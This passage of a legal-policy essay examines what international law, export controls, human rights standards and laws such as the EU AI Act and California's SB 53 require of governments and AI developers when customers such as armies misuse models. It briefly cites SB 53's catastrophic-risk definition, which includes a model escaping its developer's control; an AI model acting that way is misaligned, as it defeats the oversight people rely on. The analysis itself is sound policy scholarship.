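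Jurisdiction is harder to establish for AI than it was for ships. The developer may have its headquarters in one country and its servers in another, while the army operates in a third. If the requests run through servers in the developer's home state, one can fairly argue that someone is using that state's territory to cause harm. The argument is weaker if the company only has its head office there. The *Srebrenica* judgment based the duty on a state's influence instead of territory, but only for genocide.

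It is also disputed whether the no-harm principle covers this kind of injury. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm deal with physical effects of activities in a state's territory. Coco and Dias argue that the underlying custom is wider and began with disputes about matters such as weapons and propaganda. The commission began studying due diligence more broadly in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work, according to its *Due diligence in international law* (2025). Ridings links the topic's current relevance to the climate opinion in particular. The LCIL International Law Centre Podcast advertised her lecture on whether the court had opened the way to a general duty not to harm other states, or had kept due diligence as a standard that belongs to some other obligation. If it is only a standard, anyone who wants governments to regulate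 AI suppliers must first identify the obligation it belongs to.

### From regulating developers to monitoring customers

Even if a state has to regulate its AI developers, it would still have a wide choice of means. The rulings required Albania to warn ships and Serbia to use its influence, but let Uruguay design its own impact assessments. None required a state to make a private supplier monitor its customers.

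Coco and Dias don't say that states must make developers monitor their customers either. They propose impact assessments throughout a system's life, covering harms that third parties might foreseeably cause by selling or using it. They also recommend independent audits, human oversight, and laws that let victims obtain a remedy. A government could do all of this without requiring developers to read any customer's requests. Coco and Dias add that any monitoring must respect a state's other obligations, including the right to privacy.

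A government's choice of measures can narrow in particular circumstances. Suppose a government has credible evidence that a deployer is using a model to select civilians for attack, and only the developer can see the requests. If the government didn't ask the developer to check, it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures. This supports giving governments the power to order an investigation, and perhaps requiring developers to report serious misuse they discover. It does not support requiring developers to monitor every customer continuously, because the government's duty to act came from specific evidence.

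### Does so flexible a standard decide anything?

Cockburn complained in 1872 that "due diligence" was "vague and uncertain", and lawyers still complain about it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* notes that Ridings's first report acknowledges a lack of clarity. Oyarzábal's *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) calls the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law. Forlati's *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* observes that the ICJ avoided spelling out what the duty to prevent genocide requires and limited responsibility to manifest breaches. A government would learn almost nothing from these cases about how long developers should keep their customers' records.

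But results under the standard have depended on the facts. The Geneva arbitrators held Britain liable for three cruisers and their tenders, cleared it over six other ships, and set aside five more for lack of evidence. Britain was held liable for the *Alabama* largely because of the warnings it received and how it responded to them, while the claim in *Osman* failed because there was no clear enough warning. Due diligence therefore seems to work reasonably well for judging a government that knew of a danger and did little. It is much less useful for deciding how hard a government, or a developer acting on its orders, must look for misuse that nobody has reported.

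### The hypothetical case under due diligence

The integrator's government is in the position closest to Britain's in the *Alabama* case. The integrator adapted a model for intelligence work and sold it to an army. If the government had warnings about that army, it should have acted on them before the sale, particularly if the software was going onto the army's own network. An order after delivery could come too late, as Britain's order to detain the *Alabama* did.

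The developer's government is at first in a position more like Britain's when the *Sea King* left London, because a general-purpose model went abroad and another company turned it into a military tool. The journalist's letter to the developer does not change this by itself. If the journalist publishes the findings, or the victims' government sends a formal complaint, the developer's government can no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

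What the government must do next depends on how the model is accessed. If the integrator's software still calls the developer's servers, the government could have the developer investigate and suspend the account, with little effect on anyone else. If the model is rented through a cloud company, the government could approach that company. If the army runs its own copy, the government could at most have the developer stop updates.

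The developer would owe nothing under these rulings. The arbitrators made Britain pay for the damage done by the *Alabama* and ordered nothing from the Laird yard, which built the ship. Even a claim against the developer's government might end without compensation, as the claim over Srebrenica did, if the victims' state could not prove that suspending the account would have stopped the attacks. That would be very difficult to prove if the army could replace the model with an open-weight one within days.

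## Export licensing and checks on end use

Today the Laird yard would need a government licence to deliver a ship like the *Alabama*. Most governments control exports of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. These controls bind companies directly, unlike Common Article 1 and due diligence, but they mostly regulate the decision to supply and contain far fewer rules on what a supplier must do afterwards.

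### How governments license arms

The main global agreement is the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). It covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and some parts.

Under Article 6, a state must refuse an export that would violate a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows, "at the time of authorization", that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. If the state only suspects this, Article 7 requires it to assess whether someone could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law. It must consider ways to reduce the risk, such as a programme agreed with the importing state, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

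Article 11 deals with diversion, in which arms reach someone the exporting state did not authorise. The state must assess this risk before export, and may vet the parties or demand documents. If it later detects a diversion, it must take appropriate measures, such as warning other governments. This duty continues after delivery, but it concerns who has the arms, so it does not cover an army that keeps its rifles and shoots civilians with them.

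The treaty is much weaker if a government learns of such shootings after granting a licence. Under Article 7, the state is then only "encouraged to reassess the authorization".

EU governments follow a stricter common standard than the Arms Trade Treaty, Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP. They must refuse a licence for military equipment if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use it for serious violations of international humanitarian law. A government could read the treaty's word "overriding" as permission to weigh that risk against the benefits of a sale, which the EU test does not allow. The EU rules also require governments to have reliable knowledge of the end use before they grant a licence, usually from a certificate signed by the buyer. Like the treaty, the rules encourage governments to reassess licences they have already granted but do not require it.

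All these duties belong to the licensing state. The manufacturer has to apply for the licence and obey its conditions, but neither agreement requires it to monitor what the buyer does. The treaty's categories also leave out general-purpose software, and the United States, where many leading AI developers are based, has never ratified it.

### Reviewing a licence after the facts change

The war in Gaza led to several lawsuits over whether governments could leave existing licences in place. In 2016 the Netherlands had issued a general licence for exporting F-35 fighter parts to countries including Israel. Three Dutch organisations sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the government to stop the exports to Israel within seven days. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that judges could not make the risk assessment themselves. But it required the minister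 to reassess the licence under the clear-risk test within six weeks and kept the exports on hold in the meantime.

The British courts gave ministers more freedom. In September 2024 the government suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 licences for Israel because it saw a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of international humanitarian law. It exempted F-35 parts that went into a shared international pool, arguing that a suspension would disrupt the whole fleet. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. The High Court dismissed the claim in June 2025, holding that the decision belonged to ministers who answer to Parliament, so the government could lawfully keep supplying the parts despite the risk it had found.

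Nicaragua took Germany to the International Court of Justice over German arms exports to Israel. In April 2024 the court declined, by 15 votes to 1, to order emergency measures. It noted that Germany had a legal framework for assessing exports and that the value of its licences had fallen sharply since late 2023. It also reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties in a conflict. The court refused Germany's request to dismiss the case, but did not decide whether Germany had broken the law.

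These cases support a continuing duty on governments to review licences, at least in the Netherlands, but they impose no such duty on manufacturers. They also depended on continuing supply. The Dutch order mattered because F-35s keep needing parts, whereas a court could have done little about a finished weapon already in Israel.

### Exporters that must ask questions

Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's control list. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that a national authority can tell an exporter it needs a licence for such an item. The exporter must also notify the authority if its own due diligence reveals that the items are intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. The authority then decides whether to require a licence.

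The duty to notify under Article 5 concerns items that the exporter "proposes to export", according to the text quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5*. Under this wording, a company that discovers abuse after delivery has nothing to notify unless it plans to send more. The duty also depends on what the exporter's due diligence has found, so a company that barely looks may have little to report. The Commission tried to fill this gap with its 2024 guidelines, which explain how exporters should examine a product's potential for misuse and the parties to the sale. But the guidelines are not legally binding, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls* points out.

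A general-purpose model probably doesn't count as a cyber-surveillance item. Guidance summarised by WorldECR describes these items as "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Ordinary microphones and cameras usually fall outside the definition even though people can spy with them, and a general-purpose model is similar in this respect. A product that an integrator builds on the model to search intercepted messages for suspects is much more likely to count.

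In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports. Many of its rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a user or use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. In its guidance on knowing one's customer, BIS tells exporters to watch for red flags, such as a buyer who is evasive about the end use, and to resolve them before going ahead. Without a red flag, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and does not have to go looking for misuse.

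BIS enforced this approach in 2025 against Cadence Design Systems, which sells software for designing chips. One of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS accused Cadence of having "reason to know" the customer's real identity. Cadence's lawyers had spotted the red flags and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to an associated entity. Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and faced penalties and forfeitures totalling $140 million.

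BIS said that the later exports violated General Prohibition 10, which bars a company from selling, transferring or servicing an item if it knows that an export violation involving the item has occurred or is about to occur. A supplier that learns an earlier shipment was illegal must therefore stop maintaining the product, which is close to a duty to suspend a customer. But the rule applies only when there is a breach of export rules, and a customer that received software lawfully and then used it to attack civilians would not necessarily have committed one.

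### What inspectors check

The United States has the best-documented programmes for checking on exported arms after delivery, and they help show how much supervision a government manages when it does the checking itself. The U.S. Code's *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services* requires the president to set up monitoring that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that recipients obey American rules on the use, transfer and security of what they receive. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers sales by companies, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers transfers between governments.

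Blue Lantern makes a few hundred checks a year, some before licensing and some after shipment. In the 2024 fiscal year it began 292 checks and closed 341, and 123 of those closed (36%) were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The following year it began more than 390 in 82 countries and closed more than 350, with 27% unfavourable, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. These rates are a poor estimate of the rate for arms exports in general, because officials choose cases that look risky.

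In 2025 the most common reason for an unfavourable finding was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, followed by unreliable foreign parties or derogatory information about them, with 29. In another 20 cases, officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. The 2024 list of leading causes also included unlicensed parties and four unauthorised transfers. Neither year's list included use of the arms against civilians.

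BIS makes more checks on dual-use exports. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. For comparison, BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, and many exports don't need a licence.

Golden Sentry has two levels. In routine monitoring, American officials in each country must observe at least one supplied item every quarter. They often do this during other work. Enhanced monitoring covers sensitive equipment, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, and requires officials to inspect storage sites and check serial numbers every year. The routine standard can be very easy to meet. *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that officials had completed one check by looking at a social media post. The post showed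 workers loading Covid-19 vaccines onto an American-supplied aircraft.

Golden Sentry checks whether recipients still have the equipment and keep it secure. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had not designed the program to verify how recipients use the equipment. The department expected to hear of misuse mainly from third parties, such as journalists, but it did not reliably follow up on their reports. Neither the Defense Department nor the State Department investigated a 2018 article alleging that Honduran military police had killed and injured civilians with American-made rifles.

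The same audit describes a conspicuous case of alleged misuse in Guatemala, to which the United States had given 220 Jeeps for operations such as fighting drug trafficking. In August 2018 the Guatemalan government allegedly sent seven of them to intimidate American and international organisations, and the Defense Department concluded that the targets had included US embassy staff. American agencies reviewed at least five allegations about the Jeeps over three years, but at first recorded only one in their tracking documents. Golden Sentry did not cover the Jeeps, though officials said that including them would not have changed the response.

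By February 2025, the Defense Department's tracker listed 158 possible violations of arms agreements worldwide, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Officials had learned of 12 from news reports or social media and of 15 from the recipients. The State Department, which is supposed to investigate, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. One State Department official had not looked into a report that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, although the tracker listed the missile's serial number. GAO examined 12 incidents in detail and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation.

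War makes it difficult even to keep count of sensitive equipment sent abroad. *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024), in Breaking Defense, reports that in June 2023 the Pentagon had not properly inventoried $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive equipment it had sent to Ukraine. *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025), by the Pentagon's inspector general, then examined the monitoring of equipment sent to Israel. By November 2024 the department had records for only 44% of the items under enhanced monitoring there, down from 69% before the war, according to Noury (2025), in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*. Officials also could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions.

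As early as 2000, GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* reported that the Defense Department had not effectively carried out its duty to observe and report on how foreign governments used American arms. The department later told members of Congress that monitoring operational use was "not feasible". A letter from senators, published by Vote Smart as *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State to Improve*, quotes the department's reasons: the volume of equipment, too few staff, lack of access to the fighting, and danger to its personnel.

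Some of those reasons do not apply to a model on the developer's own servers. The developer can read logs without visiting a battlefield and use software to sort through large volumes of requests. A model installed on an isolated system is harder to check than a missile store, because an inspector can count missiles but could not tell from a server's serial number whether someone had copied the model.

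### Model weights and remote access

For a short time, the United States seemed set to license exports of AI models themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and certain model weights. The control on weights, classified as ECCN 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless their weights were openly published.

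The control never had much practical effect. In May 2025, before companies had to comply fully, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The United States therefore now has no export control specific to model weights, though general restrictions can still apply if a developer sends unpublished weights to an embargoed country or a listed organisation.

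Even the abandoned control would not have covered the most common way of using a model. It applied to transfers of the weights, but a customer who uses a model on the developer's servers never receives them. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS reasoned similarly that renting computing power to a user does not in itself export anything to that user.

Export law works best when an identifiable item goes to a named recipient on a particular date. An official can examine both the item and the recipient before approving or refusing the export. A hosted model fits this process poorly because the developer may update it every few weeks, and one customer may use it for translation in the morning and target selection in the afternoon. An official who issued a licence when the customer opened its account would know little about either use. To license each request, officials would have to monitor use themselves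 or make the developer do it.

The November 2026 rule addresses remote access only to chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on sensitive technology. The licence requirement still applies to the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

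This rule covers more of what happens after delivery than most export controls do. It can apply when a data centre changes from a permitted use to serving such customers above the threshold, even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence. Operators will therefore have to keep track of who their customers are and how much computing power each one uses, but they don't have to find out what the customers do with it. For example, the threshold counts use by a Chinese drug company but not by a European firm that sells surveillance tools to dictators.

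The Cloud Security Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report bad actors. Permitting voluntary reports would add little if companies already had a general duty to make them.

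One existing American rule covers services even when nothing is shipped. It forbids US citizens and companies from knowingly supporting military intelligence bodies in China, Russia and several other countries without a licence. An American developer that knowingly answered requests from Chinese military intelligence could break this rule even if the model's weights never left its servers.

### Licensing the targeting software

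In the hypothetical case, export law puts the heaviest burden on the integrator, which sold a foreign army software that ranks people for attack. The EU's list of military equipment includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence, so an integrator in the EU would probably need a licence. Its government would have to refuse one if there was a clear risk that the army might use the software for serious violations. If the product fell outside the military list, it might be a cyber-surveillance item, in which case the integrator would have to report what it had learned about the army's plans through due diligence.

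If the journalist's findings appeared after the government had granted the licence, a Dutch court might well require the minister to reconsider it. A British court might leave the decision to ministers even if they accepted that the risk was real. Either government could also require the integrator, as a condition of the licence, to report on the army's use of the software, and the integrator would then have a duty to supervise its customer.

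A developer's duties under American export law depend heavily on whose army is using its model. If an American developer receives a letter saying that its model is helping Chinese military intelligence choose targets, the letter is an obvious red flag that the developer would have to investigate. Continuing the service once it knew the letter was true could be illegal. If the army belongs to an American ally, the same letter could describe a war crime without giving the developer any reason under export law to stop. The American rules on knowledge mostly concern who the customer is, where it is, and a few forbidden uses such as building nuclear or chemical weapons.

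Whether the model itself is exported also depends on how the customer gets access to it. If the integrator's software calls the developer's servers, the developer is probably not exporting the model, though the integrator may still be exporting its own product. If the army runs a copy on its own network, someone has exported the software, and a government can send inspectors. Using Golden Sentry's methods, they could confirm that the software was still on the right server and secured as required, but they would not learn whom the army had used it to attack.

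## Standards and laws addressed to companies

Export law governs whom a company may supply, but it contains few rules for a company whose lawful customer starts harming people. Standards on business and human rights cover that situation. They are voluntary, but far more demanding for AI developers than current statutes, which mostly require developers to assess their models, publish information and report serious incidents.

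### The UN Guiding Principles

The main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, every company, whatever its size, should respect human rights and carry out due diligence. Due diligence here means continually looking for harm connected with the company's business, acting on what is found, checking whether the action worked and explaining publicly what was done. In armed conflict, companies should also respect international humanitarian law. The principles expressly create no new obligations in international law.

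How a company should respond to a harm depends on its connection to that harm. A company *causes* harm if its own conduct produces it, for example if a developer carelessly publishes its users' medical questions. The company should then stop and provide a remedy. A company *contributes* to harm if it helps or encourages someone else to do it, as a developer would if it adapted a model for a police force that it knew was hunting dissidents. It should then end its own part, share in the remedy, and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm. A harm can also be *directly linked* to a company's products through a business relationship, even if the company did not contribute to it. For example, an insurer might secretly use a developer's model to reject claims from an ethnic minority. The developer should try to prevent or reduce the harm, but the principles do not require it to provide the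 remedy.

Most misuse by deployers would begin as a direct link for the developer, but it may become a contribution. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who led the drafting, wrote in 2017 that the line between the two depends on factors including how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. A developer can therefore become a contributor if it receives solid evidence of abuse and keeps serving the customer as before.

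In the principles, "leverage" means a company's ability to change a wrongdoer's conduct. A developer that hosts its own model has some leverage because it can restrict or close an account, much as Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025. A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, perhaps by working with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether doing so would itself hurt people. Closing a health ministry's account, for instance, could interrupt treatment. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it must accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

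A company can use leverage most simply over its suppliers, as when a clothing brand threatens to take its orders elsewhere. An AI developer has to threaten to cut off a customer instead, and a customer that can switch to an open-weight model within days has little reason to give in.

The international rulings on due diligence left open how hard anyone must look for unreported misuse. The commentary on the Guiding Principles gives a rough answer, which is that a company with too many business partners to examine them all should identify where the risk is greatest, based on factors such as where its clients operate, and start there. Under this approach, a developer with 18,000 business customers would not have to read a bakery's requests, but it could hardly justify failing to check how an army at war uses its model.

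Courts can give the principles some legal force. In 2021 the district court in The Hague used them to help define the care that Shell owed under Dutch law. It ordered the oil company to cut its own emissions and to make a serious effort to reduce those of customers who burn its fuel. The appeal court cancelled the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit emissions, but it could not derive a specific percentage cut from the law, and it thought other companies would take over the trade if Shell stopped reselling fuel. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that sued, took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. An AI developer would surely also argue that other suppliers would take its place. That argument is less convincing if the customer depends on the developer's engineers or needs a model that nobody else can match.

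### The OECD Guidelines

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes similar recommendations in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which about fifty governments have committed to promote. A 2023 update made clear that due diligence extends downstream to business relationships with organisations that license, buy or use a company's products, including state bodies. Relationships with private consumers generally do not count, although a company can still contribute to harm that consumers do. This distinction between organisations and consumers is similar to the one between deployers and individual chatbot users.

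Under the update, companies should also carry out enhanced due diligence in armed conflict and where the risk of gross abuses is high, including looking for violations of international humanitarian law.

Each participating government must run a National Contact Point, an office that receives complaints against companies and offers mediation. In 2015 the British office ruled on a complaint that Gamma International had supplied surveillance software that Bahrain used against activists. The office could not confirm that the company had supplied Bahrain, but it criticised Gamma for lacking a human rights policy and adequate due diligence. A complaint can therefore partly succeed without proof of what a customer did, which is useful when the customer's records are secret. However, the office could only make recommendations and could not award damages or stop a sale.

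### Applying the standards in wartime

The Global Network Initiative brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Its *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) considers what companies should do when the customer is a government at war. The paper acknowledges that a company may not be able to see what a government does with cloud services or AI, and that a peacetime contract can quickly become a wartime one.

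The initiative advises companies to do much of their due diligence before signing a contract. A company should examine the government's human rights record and ask whether it will have any meaningful way to prevent misuse, given how little it may see later. This advice would rule out isolated installations in which the developer could neither monitor nor switch off its model, unless it had another good reason to trust the army running it. The civil society experts whom the initiative consulted also want contracts to let companies leave if a government breaks the terms or international law.

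After delivery, the company should pay attention to press reports, outside organisations and its own staff. Companies find it much easier to investigate an allegation that names a product, a customer and a harm than a general complaint that their services hurt people. The initiative also recommends a toolkit by the consultancy BSR and the non-profit JustPeace Labs. The toolkit's nine steps include deciding in advance what will trigger closer scrutiny, assessing the conflict, and consulting people the company's services may affect.

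The Global Network Initiative describes companies as bearing responsibilities under international humanitarian law and human rights law. This fairly describes what the UN Guiding Principles expect of companies, but it goes too far if the Initiative means that the treaties generally bind them.

There is little public evidence of how well AI developers meet these standards. Companies in the initiative said they had dedicated teams and carried out conflict assessments, but its confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from learning which company does what. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers in its July 2025 AI Safety Index and gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. The index covered subjects such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and a developer could score well on all of them while knowing very little about its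 military customers.

### What the EU AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's other rules but not the main duties on these companies.

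Under the EU AI Act, a model developer's basic duty is to supply information. Since August 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can do and where it fails. Most developers of free, open-source models are exempt. The documentation must describe the developer's usage policy, but the Act leaves the policy's contents largely to the developer and does not require integrators to report back on what they do with the model.

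The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists duties to evaluate the model, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from the model's use, so its responsibilities continue after release. But the Act limits "systemic risk" to large-scale risks with a significant impact on the EU market. That would cover widespread use of a model to attack power grids, but almost certainly not one employer's use of it to cheat its workers.

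A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that year, while Meta refused.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must monitor models with systemic risk after release. They can collect user feedback, watch code repositories and social media, keep logs in ways that protect privacy, and track violations of their usage restrictions. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they must respond, for example by restricting use or withdrawing the model from the market.

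This is the closest that the Act's rules for general-purpose models come to a duty to monitor deployers. But its purpose is to estimate systemic risk, and the Code gives developers considerable choice of method. A developer that relied on outside testers and user reports might comply without examining any particular customer's account.

Signatories must also look for serious incidents and report them to the authorities. For example, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. The Code suggests checking police and media reports, so a newspaper investigation could lead to a reporting duty even if the developer had never read the customer's logs. The definition of a serious incident fits accidents better than deliberate abuse. If an army kills its intended targets, it may not think anything went wrong, and the developer might not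 classify the deaths as an incident either.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model and order its recall.

### When a customer changes the purpose

The Act separately regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, policing and border control. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations. For example, a police force that converted an office assistant into a tool for assessing suspects would have to make the tool comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

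The original supplier is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. It must hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and how it fails, and give targeted access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. It therefore benefits from putting this prohibition in its usage policy, even if it never enforces it.

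A company that supplies only a model, not a finished system, can less easily avoid helping, because a separate paragraph requires it to agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on what information and technical assistance it will give. Publishing the model under an open-source licence does not remove this duty, though it would for most other software components.

Giving responsibility to whoever changes a system's purpose makes sense because that organisation knows what it wants the system to do, but this works much less well if the organisation hides the change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and AI agents can be hard to determine. A customer and its supplier could each believe the other was responsible.

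Under the European Commission's guidance, a customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, a threshold discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the original developer usually remains responsible for the model. An integrator may still be responsible for the system it has built on top, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that obligations can apply at both levels.

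Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after sale, partly with data from deployers, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This duty typically falls on the integrator. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

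### A narrow duty to correct misuse

The Digital Omnibus comes closer to requiring supervision in its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. It covers systems intended for this purpose and some that are not.

According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), if such output is reasonably foreseeable and users can reproduce it, a company may not market the system without reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to "correct observed or reported misuse". Suitable safeguards include abuse detection and a complaints procedure. If the company keeps control of its system, for example through a web interface, they could also include ways to track and report misuse. What counts as a reasonable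 correction depends partly on how the company released the system, so publishers of open weights may have less to do.

This is a continuing duty that depends on what users do and how they get access. It covers only sexual images for now, though legislators could write a similar duty for other kinds of misuse. Automated filters can often recognise sexual images from the output alone, but a developer would find it much harder to recognise an unlawful attack from a list of names. Because the ban concerns AI systems, a developer that supplies only the underlying model could argue that the integrator must provide the safeguards.

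### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act if companies or governments market or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether the operator is an army or a private contractor.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system that its maker sells to both soldiers and border police remains within the Act. The exclusion also refers to systems, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to European hospitals must still document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, assess that risk, even if an army also buys access. But the Act does not regulate the army's own targeting system, and it gives the developer no specific duties regarding that system.

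### The EU due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 turned parts of the UN and OECD standards into binding law. Legislators narrowed it in early 2026, before it applied to any company. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and non-EU companies with an EU turnover above €1.5 billion. They must comply from July 2029. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability. Companies no longer have to end a harmful business relationship as a last resort, though they may still have to suspend it.

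For AI developers, the narrowing matters less than the legislators' decision in 2024 to limit which downstream activities the directive covers. The directive applies to a company's "chain of activities", which downstream includes only the distribution, transport and storage of its products by partners acting for the company. Even these activities are excluded for a controlled product once a government has authorised its export.

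Under the directive, a large developer may have to investigate how a contractor treats the workers who label its training data, but it will not have to investigate what an insurer or an army does with the finished model. Under the UN Guiding Principles it should investigate both, so a developer that planned its due diligence around the directive would overlook most downstream misuse.

### California and New York

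California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, a developer must disclose its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

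The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful operations by the US military.

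New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach after amendments in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

Neither law requires developers to screen their customers or monitor all use. But SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding. If a large developer says in its framework that it will monitor accounts for attempts to build biological weapons and then fails to do so, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A drawback is that this gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

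### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

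At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the directors' committees meet by 31 January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

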